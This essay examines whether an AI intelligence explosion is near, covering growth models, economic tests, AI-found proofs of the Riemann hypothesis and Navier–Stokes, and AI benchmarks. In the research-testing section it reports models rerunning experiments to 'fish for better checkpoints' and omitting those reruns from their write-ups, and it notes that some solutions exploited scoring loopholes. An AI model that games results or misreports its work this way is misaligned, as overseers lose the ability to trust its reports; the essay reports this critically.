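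*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes measuring how close a system is to hyperbolic growth by how much its speed of improvement rises when its capability rises by 1%. If the speed also rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential. If it rises by less, growth is slower than exponential. If the rise stays above 1% and no physical limit intervenes, capability in the equations reaches infinity in finite time. Researchers don't agree on how to measure capability, so the test is hard to apply cleanly.

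### The intelligence explosion and its critics

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is still central to debate about AI safety. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improving AI is near.

Chalmers identifies the most important assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, then after 49 generations the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers also considers a case in which a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains then shrink so quickly that the machines never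 become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He writes that a fairly small difference in ability between them led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad gives two good replies. The first is that the example comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it is poor evidence about the fiftieth generation of self-improving machines. The second is that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers, so greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability.

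Thorstad argues more broadly that ideas become harder to find, as fish do in a pond once people have caught the easy ones. He cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, which measures research productivity, meaning progress per unit of research effort. The paper found that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. The decline is steeper in drug research, where American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.

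The chip figures are weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than they look. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the research effort needed to keep up that pace doubled only about four times. If the chips had been doing the research themselves, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, the supply of research would have grown far faster than the need for it, and progress would have sped up. Diminishing returns slow an intelligence explosion but need not prevent one.

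The same calculation gives the opposite result for the American economy. Bloom and colleagues found that its research productivity had fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, while its output for given inputs rose only a few times over. If the number of researchers had grown only as fast as that output, it would not have made up for the fall in research productivity, and the shortfall would have kept growing. So progress could explode in chip design without exploding in medicine, and a claim about human lifespan depends on progress in medicine exploding.

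Thorstad also points out that the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. Suppose that nine-tenths of the time needed to build a better AI is spent thinking and the rest is spent waiting for factories to make chips. Even if thinking became instantaneous, the whole process would be only ten times as fast. Physical limits on chips are a further constraint, though computers are still far from the ultimate limits.

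Thorstad's last objection is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in results. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues that found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. He adds that the best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and that it would be odd to say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

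However, whether an improvement counts as linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and 800 points means about a hundred to one. If a player's rating rises steadily, their odds against a fixed opponent therefore rise exponentially. Chalmers grants that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He suggests avoiding the word "intelligence" and asking about particular abilities. Programming might be self-amplifying, because better programmers can write better programming systems. Other abilities would then explode only if they rise along with programming, which he finds more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

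### What exactly would explode

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who shares most of Chalmers's views, doubts that an explosion in speed would be an explosion in intelligence. He imagines a society of simulated people in a simulated world. If engineers doubled the speed of the people and their world together, the people would notice nothing, except perhaps that the outside world had slowed down. Outsiders would see them speed up until nobody could follow. In the end the simulation might look like random noise, because highly compressed information does.

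Intelligence might also have a maximum. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that many children know, and no superintelligence can improve on it. Chess has one too, although it would take far too long to compute. Hutter and Shane Legg have defined intelligence as average success across all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The score cannot go above 1, and the agent with the highest score, which Hutter calls AIXI, is uncomputable. Real machines could therefore keep getting closer to the maximum without reaching it.

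He shows how to turn this into a singularity on paper by replacing a program's score, I, with a new score, 1/(1 − I). A program that goes from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 on the old scale goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000 on the new one, and as the old score approaches 1, the new one goes to infinity. The program plays the same on either scale, so an equation that reaches infinity may reflect the choice of units more than the abilities of machines.

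The thesis could be true even if there is a ceiling, because humans may be well below it. Hutter thinks we probably are, though he can't rule out that we are near it. He adds that a tiny advantage might still decide which of two competitors survives when both are close to the ceiling.

### Economic tests for a singularity

Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in economic data instead of in computers. He started from the fact that people need physical goods such as food as well as information. Cheaper computing would make growth explode only if computers could readily replace other inputs, above all human labour, or if consumers spent a growing share of their money on computing. If a hospital always needs a certain number of nurses per patient, even free computing would eventually stop increasing the number of patients it can treat.

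Computers do not have to replace workers perfectly for economic growth to accelerate. *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of Nordhaus's simulations, in which the labour force stays constant and technology makes capital 10% more productive each year. As long as computers can replace workers somewhat more easily than in the standard borderline case, growth keeps accelerating even though the rate of innovation never changes.

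Nordhaus's 2015 paper applied seven tests for an economic singularity to American data, and two came out positive. The final version (Nordhaus 2021) had six tests. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows three of these alongside nine measures of its own, some of them closely related.

| Expected if a singularity is approaching | Nordhaus's result | Stanford, 1 July 2026 |
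|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth accelerates | No | No change from recent levels |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Not tracked |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Yes | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Productivity gains missing from official statistics increase | No | Not tracked |

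Even the positive results put the singularity far in the future. Nordhaus set the threshold at economic growth of 20% a year, which his model reached when about 80% of income went to the owners of capital. At the pace of change since 2000, that would happen around 2100. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

Of Stanford's 12 indicators, two showed strong evidence of an economic transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The researchers see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Even a slow rise that began long before modern AI can be rated strong, because they compare recent values with what would have been likely had each measure stayed around its 2010 level. Both of the strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, continue older upward trends. On the other hand, the researchers dropped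 Nordhaus's test of capital relative to output because AI might make each machine so productive that the ratio falls. One of his negative results may therefore not count against a singularity.

A reply to the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* objects that Nordhaus used a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions. His dates also share a weakness with Kurzweil's, because both come from extending a trend. Hyperbolic growth is slow at first, and in the table above x takes 10 of the 20 years to double once. So economic tests like these could confirm that an explosion had begun, but they might not give much warning.

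Other models reach a singularity in different ways. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that collect data as they work and use it to become more productive. Accumulating either data or machines alone can produce only finite growth, but accumulating both can make output infinite in finite time. As with the population curve, this is a mathematical result, and its practical meaning depends on how long the assumptions hold.

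### Measurements from 2026

Recent figures for AI show very fast growth, though not all of it is accelerating. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents a question. Within 18 months, it cost 0.04 cents. By comparison, Kurzweil's fastest rate for computing was a doubling each year. The Epoch AI figure includes better software as well as cheaper chips, but it measures how quickly an existing ability becomes cheap, not how quickly the best systems improve.

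In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published in October, Epoch AI estimated the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. That total has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. This is still exponential growth, and far faster than almost anything else in the economy, but hyperbolic growth requires a rising growth rate, and the rate has fallen. A defender of the singularity thesis could reply that better software can make up for slower growth in hardware, as the falling cost of reaching a given benchmark score suggests.

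Besides the rise in incorporations, Kahn reports that new sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year, the largest jump in the company's history. The typical business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the typical 2025 newcomer had at the same stage. These figures are striking, but they cover only one company's customers over less than a year. An analysis of census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute found that the number of one-person firms had risen 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. The institute attributes the increase to AI tools that let one person run a business without employees. That could be an important change in how people work and still add little to national output.

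The evidence on productivity is mixed. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the claim that American productivity growth doubled in 2025. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* puts it at about 1.9% that year, slightly below the long-run average of 2%. Both can be roughly right if growth was unusually low in 2024. Neither figure is close to the 20% economic growth that Nordhaus had in mind.

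Quiggin reposted his old review in October because he thought it contained the analysis that the current debate about AI and growth needs. He first argued in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) that the effect of computing on economic growth depends on how much more computing people buy as the price falls. If the price halves and people buy three times as much, they spend 50% more on computing, and its share of the economy grows. If they buy only 50% more, they spend 25% less, and its share shrinks. In the first case, very fast progress in computing eventually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In the second, computing matters less and less to overall growth, however good it gets.

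For decades the result was close to the dividing line, so spending on information technology stayed a roughly constant share of the economy. In November, Quiggin (2026) thought it slightly more likely that AI would transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave many others largely unaffected, though he wrote that nobody could be sure. He accepts that superintelligent agents would take over the economy if they existed. His argument is therefore weakest against someone who expects AI to do nearly every kind of work, because buyers could then switch to it from almost anything else. Nordhaus wrote that to do all that work, machines would have to lay hands on patients and read bedtime stories to children.

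## Famous questions that machines have answered

Machines have now settled several questions that seemed to require human insight. The best examples come from mathematics, and most of the famous ones date from 2026.

Computers had played a smaller part in famous proofs before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which Alfred Kempe had failed to prove in 1879. They showed that any map must contain at least one of more than a thousand arrangements of regions, and a computer confirmed that none of these could occur in a smallest map that needed five colours. Appel and Haken had devised the strategy, and the computer only worked through the cases. Many mathematicians still disliked a proof that nobody could check by hand.

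In 2026 AI models began to supply the strategy as well. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n dots on a page can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only slightly faster than n. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Six months later, a model helped to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics.

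### What the Riemann hypothesis says

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and near a large number x about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Aaronson suggests imagining that each number x has an independent 1/ln x chance of being prime. For the numbers up to a million, these chances add up to about 78,627, which is 129 more than the true count of 78,498.

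The hypothesis is that the error never grows much faster than the square root of n, roughly what one would expect if the primes were random. It implies that the error is at most 550 for n = 1 million, and at most 1.1 million for n = 1 trillion. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to 1 trillion.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at infinitely many points. Some of these zeros are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Each of the others adds a wave to the count of primes, and the hypothesis is that all of them have a real part of exactly ½. A zero with a larger real part would add a wave that grew faster than the square root of n.

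Computers have confirmed the Riemann hypothesis for more than 12 trillion zeros of the zeta function, but this does not prove it. Confirmed cases can mislead. For example, the logarithmic integral, which estimates the number of primes up to n, is too high for every n anyone has tested, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low for infinitely many n.

### How Alpöge and Claude found a proof

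On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. The work took about six weeks and started from a result that OpenAI had announced on 6 October. Alpöge knew of two ideas that worked well together in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real one. After that he was often a spectator, and he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

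*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into three steps.

1. Take a certain weighted sum over the primes. However far along the number line one goes, there are later stretches, each running from some number Y to Y^(3/2), in which the sum never rises much above the level that the hypothesis predicts.
2. If the zeta function had a zero with a real part above ½, its wave would push the sum over that limit somewhere in those stretches. So there is no such zero.
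3. The zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line where the real part is ½. So, apart from the easy ones, there are none below ½ either.

Almost all the difficulty is in the first step, which uses long chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using chains of about √x lifts, which Alpöge expected would astonish other mathematicians.

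Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had said in March that such a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. As far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof needed no new type of mathematics, but it may well have needed new connections. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* compares five Lean proofs, two found with AI and three by people. The Riemann proof covers the most fields, about 12 of the 35 on his map, and has the highest share of links between steps that join two different fields, at 29%. Five proofs are too few to establish a general difference between people and AI, and Zador, a neuroscientist, sorted the steps into fields automatically.

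He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. The comparison captures the breadth of the search but leaves out Alpöge's role in choosing where Claude should look.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Alpöge released the proof as 175,187 files of Lean code rather than as an ordinary paper. The code runs to about 17 million lines, which Williams thinks is probably more than people have ever written in the language. In his announcement, Alpöge also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, a figure that news organizations around the world repeated. A few days later he apologised and explained that the page count was a joke, which he had expected mathematicians to recognise. The joke did not affect the proof, as 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026) reports.

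Lean checks proofs with a fairly small program, the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. So nobody has to trust Claude or read the 17 million lines, but people can still be misled in several ways.

The most ordinary problem is that the code proves something other than what its author meant. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, and dividing 1 by 0 also gives 0. Someone who forgets these conventions can write a formula that looks like a famous conjecture but is much easier to prove. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) warns that a proof assistant "will happily certify a flawless proof of a subtly different theorem". A person has to judge whether the formal statement has the intended meaning.

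Code can also contain a hidden assumption or exploit a bug in the kernel. Aaronson points out that past bugs allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws to prove something false.

The day after the announcement, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they dealt with each danger. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with proofs that they can never accept a false theorem. Those proofs assume set theory, and by Gödel's second theorem some such assumption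 is unavoidable, as in the dispute over Lucas and Penrose.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An error would have to get past every checker.

A second manuscript shows how much checking matters. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, a Stanford mathematician released Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis. Masullo had worked without AI and said the draft was far from ready. About ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Human referees might have needed years to establish that.

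### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each. OpenAI had solved another, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026. These equations describe how a fluid moves under pressure, friction and outside forces, and the question is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI's proof, which it also released in Lean, shows that the answer is no, because the fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time under a smooth outside force.

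No real fluid can do this, so the theorem is about the equations, which treat a fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules. The official wording of the prize problem accepts a breakdown that an outside force helps to cause, so the fluid need not be left to itself. On the same day as the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

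On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the model solved or advanced 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given it about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. The model therefore made publishable progress on about 9% of them.

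Those failures are easy to overlook. Doctors treat a case series, a report on a few remarkable patients, with caution because the significance of ten recoveries depends on how many patients took the drug. News of solved problems has the same weakness. OpenAI's release is unusually informative because the number of attempts is known, but the 9% success rate is still hard to interpret. It counts partial progress as success, and a model allowed to try repeatedly might have done better. The 4,000 problems were also clearly stated mathematical questions, so the rate is weak evidence about questions in general.

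The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, fewer than one in 200, because of a sign error. That figure covers only mistakes found within a day. The Xena Project, a group that promotes formal proof, found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code that a computer can check. People have to check the other 400 or so by reading them. Aaronson wrote in November that several AI results without Lean certificates had needed retracting, but that no results with certificates had.

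Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the Riemann hypothesis is different from earlier cases because people had been naming it for decades as the test that would matter. Until it was solved, one could reasonably suspect that AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. He is right that naming a problem in advance removes this suspicion about that problem. But it does not show how many other problems would resist the same effort, and P versus NP is still open. No list of successes can establish the computability premise, because the premise is about all significant questions.

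### Whether an unexplained proof is an answer

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, said of the Riemann proof, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." The three-step outline shows how the parts fit together, but nobody can yet explain why the first step works in an account short enough for a person to follow. Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three companies' AI models, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the hypothesis from the main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, discuss the proof.

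De Toffoli and Duede, who deny that the Lean code is yet a proof, give another reason, which concerns trust. A reader can in principle check a traditional proof alone, without trusting anyone else, but reading Alpöge's code at ten seconds a line would take more than 20 years of full-time work. This part of their objection soon became much weaker. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, which would take five or six weeks to read at the same speed. Traditional proofs can also be too long for one reader. The classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, fills thousands of pages in hundreds of papers, and mathematicians who use it mostly trust the specialists.

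Their demand for insight is harder to meet by shortening the code, and harder to apply because philosophers disagree about what mathematical understanding is. Boston Review lists several recent accounts, including the ability to reconstruct the plan behind a proof and the ability to reason successfully with its ideas.

Tao is more concerned with what mathematicians reward than with what counts as a proof. He argued in a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, published as *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to solve a problem and more for "proof digestion". By this he means explaining, refereeing and publishing results, and eventually giving each theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof". He expects proofs to become abundant, whereas journals and prizes developed when proofs were scarce. Sanderson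 (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", since proofs were only ever a proxy for understanding. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

The opposing view is that people asked whether the hypothesis was true, and now they know. Riemann wrote that one would wish for a rigorous proof, and Hilbert reportedly said that if he woke after a thousand years, his first question would be whether anybody had proved it. *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians*, an essay on the Weizmann Institute's website, distinguishes being convinced that a claim is true from understanding it. A person may have no interest in a proof that teaches them nothing, but this doesn't give them a reason to doubt its conclusion.

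Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true is also useful without an explanation of why. Yates notes that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that depend on it. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could show that it always works only by assuming a general form of the hypothesis. Alpöge's theorem covers that form, so Miller's test is now certain to be right, although nobody can explain why briefly enough for a lecture.

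This seems the better account of what it takes to answer a question. A proof that passes every check shows that a hypothesis is true, but many mathematicians care more about why it is true. Most of them already believed this hypothesis and hoped that a proof would give them new ideas. They will get those ideas from Alpöge's proof only if somebody extracts them.

Machines may do much of the work of explaining proofs. McBurnett lists several explanations that people produced with AI within ten days of the announcement, including a 73-page account that marks the steps it takes on trust. But explaining a proof well may be harder for AI than finding one, since Lean can reject a false step but no program can certify that a reader has understood. Tao calls current tools' record at exposition "decidedly mixed" but expects it to improve considerably. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*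 (2026) found that AI tends to rebuild results from foundations where a person would cite a known shortcut. This makes its proofs less intuitive to human readers, though those who know about the habit can allow for it. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) predicts that automatic explanation will be much harder than automatic formalization, because an explanation has to suit its audience.

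### From mathematics to other questions

AI has succeeded in mathematics partly because proofs are easy to check. A model that is learning to prove theorems can make millions of attempts, and a proof checker can mark each one by the same standard, however confidently it is written. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the design of better AI. Williams thinks the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because software can't check a wedding plan the way it checks a proof.

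Outside mathematics, ways of checking an answer differ mainly in the time and effort they take. A program either passes its tests or fails them, usually within minutes, although the tests may miss a fault. Confirming a predicted protein shape takes a laboratory measurement. A proposed treatment for ageing takes years to check, so a model can't learn from millions of attempts. Questions of value, such as whether to spend a billion on medicine or schools, have no agreed check.

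## Controlled tests of machine reasoning and judgement

Researchers fix the questions and scoring of a controlled test in advance, so it counts failures as well as successes, unlike news of solved problems. Since early 2025, AI models have gone from very low to high scores on several tests designed to be hard for them.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a machine can make sense of an unfamiliar problem. It is a set of simple video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the instructions to a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise cover only how to reply.

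One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to discover by experiment what each key does, how to deal with the guards, how the patrols move and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go". The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The scoring rewards players who learn in few moves. A machine that finishes a level in as many moves as a good human player gets full marks. One that needs twice as many gets (½)², or 25%, and one that needs four times as many gets about 6%. Later levels also count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in a five-level game. A machine that matches the good human player on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and fails the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × ¼)/15, or about 47%.

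When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model that matched people on the first level of each game and failed everything else would have scored about 7%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that it was the first model to reach 100% on the adapted setup, and that users were already complaining about its faults.

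The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model loses its private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it chose to write. The adapted setup preserves the reasoning and condenses it when it gets long. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the higher score to this surrounding software, or "harness". That seems too harsh, because the adapted setup contains no hints about the games, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described an older model finishing all six levels of a game with this kind of memory, when no leading model had got past the first level on the standard setup. ARC Prize argues that the standard setup treats every company's models alike, and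 that a machine with general intelligence should be able to cope with it.

Software that contains hints can greatly raise a model's score, though not on every game. In an early trial, researchers who had studied three of the games wrote a harness for playing all of them. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one of the other games but left it at 0% on another.

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve every game means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished all its levels. Many individuals would score well below 100%. GPT-6 Astra, on the adapted setup, used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer moves than machines even after machines learned to finish the games. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or some $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers less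 than $20 a game.

Practice may explain part of the rise. The foundation thinks some models had trained on many puzzles resembling those in its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the right code for turning numbers into colours although nobody had given it that code. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation keeps the scored games secret and makes them unlike the published ones, but companies can still train models on games of the same general kind. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that an open-source system built for these games, which runs offline, won a separate competition with a score of 72.56%.

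In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found the model impressive but wrote that nobody knew how robust its abilities were. He expected it to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize itself does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence, because its games have fixed rules and definite endings. Still, by September AI models could learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people do, which a critic could reasonably have denied in March.

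### Questions for specialists

Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge as well as reasoning, with 2,500 questions from almost a thousand contributors. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Long Phan and colleagues published the exam in January 2025 and reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using software tools.

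The starting score was low partly because the organisers tried each proposed question on the leading models of the time and discarded any that the models could answer. A new model could therefore have gained a few points just by making different mistakes from the old ones, but far fewer than 66.

Some of the official answers are also wrong. In 2025 the research laboratory FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the answers in chemistry and biology conflicted with published evidence. To get full marks, a machine would have to repeat the examiners' errors. The exam's makers have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions. In October the testing company Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on this set.

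### Research with no answer key

Scientists rarely choose from a list of possible answers. In two tests published in October 2026, AI models attempted open-ended problems in AI research, and the results of the two tests seem to conflict.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments. They wrote eight problems, whose details they keep secret, in areas such as selecting training data for language models and improving models that are already trained. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts, at least two on each problem, used the same agent but had no AI help with their designs. Models and experts could each use up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert attempt at each problem.

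The best expert typically needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score. The estimate is rough because there were so few problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and told them to develop a new technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human technique, absent from both models' training data, in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Even this gain came from methods already familiar to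 it. Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 at 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

Both results can be true because a researcher can do very well on TasteVal without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to compare 540 of the solutions with the research literature and found none with a truly new component. Most of the better ones combined known methods. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another set of AI research tasks, where only three of 252 solutions were novel and 16 exploited loopholes in the scoring.

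These results do not show that people are still better than models at invention, because the experts in TasteVal did not invent anything either. Epoch AI compared the two models with a technique that researchers had published because it worked. If it had given ten other human teams 3,000 hours of chip time, most of them might also have fallen well short. Its test shows only that the two models could not match one human success on one problem.

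The difference persists with newer models such as Fable 5.1, which was tested in both studies. In TasteVal, its estimated efficiency was higher than the experts', but the margin could have been due to chance. In Epoch AI's test, it tried to implement the human technique, which it had probably seen during training. It gave up after several disappointing experiments, so carrying out a good idea was evidently hard too.

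The studies also found that models handle random variation badly. Two training runs with the same settings can give slightly different scores. The strongest experts in TasteVal repeated a run at the start to measure this variation, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely did so. In Epoch AI's test, Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical runs to report the luckiest results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up entirely. Anyone using either model for research would have to check every claim it made.

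TasteVal's growth rates may be its most important figures for the idea of an intelligence explosion. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up. The models' speed at reaching results that experts can reach has therefore improved much faster than their ability to exceed those results.

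### Blind comparisons of moral advice

Because moral advice has no score for a machine to improve, researchers have asked people to rate advice without telling them whether it came from a human or a machine. This keeps prejudice about machines from affecting the ratings.

For *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults pairs of short explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong, one written by a university student and the other by GPT-4. Participants rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. After the researchers then told them that a computer had written one explanation in each pair, participants identified which one more often than chance, possibly because GPT-4 wrote better than the students.

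*AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), by Danica Dillion and colleagues, compares moral advice from GPT-4o with that of an expert, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The researchers took 50 dilemmas that readers had sent to The Ethicist, Appiah's New York Times column, and asked GPT-4o for advice on each. The 900 American participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

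Blinding matters in these experiments. In a 2024 study by Basile Garcia, Crystal Qian and Stefano Palminteri, 230 participants tended to prefer the judgements written by language models, but they agreed less often with any judgement they believed came from a machine.

All three studies measure what people think of advice. A confident, well-organised answer can please readers and still be wrong, and raters can't mark down an error they share. Many Americans in 1800 would have rated a well-written defence of slavery highly. Dillion's participants did rate how correct the advice was, but they had no answer key, so their ratings were moral opinions too.

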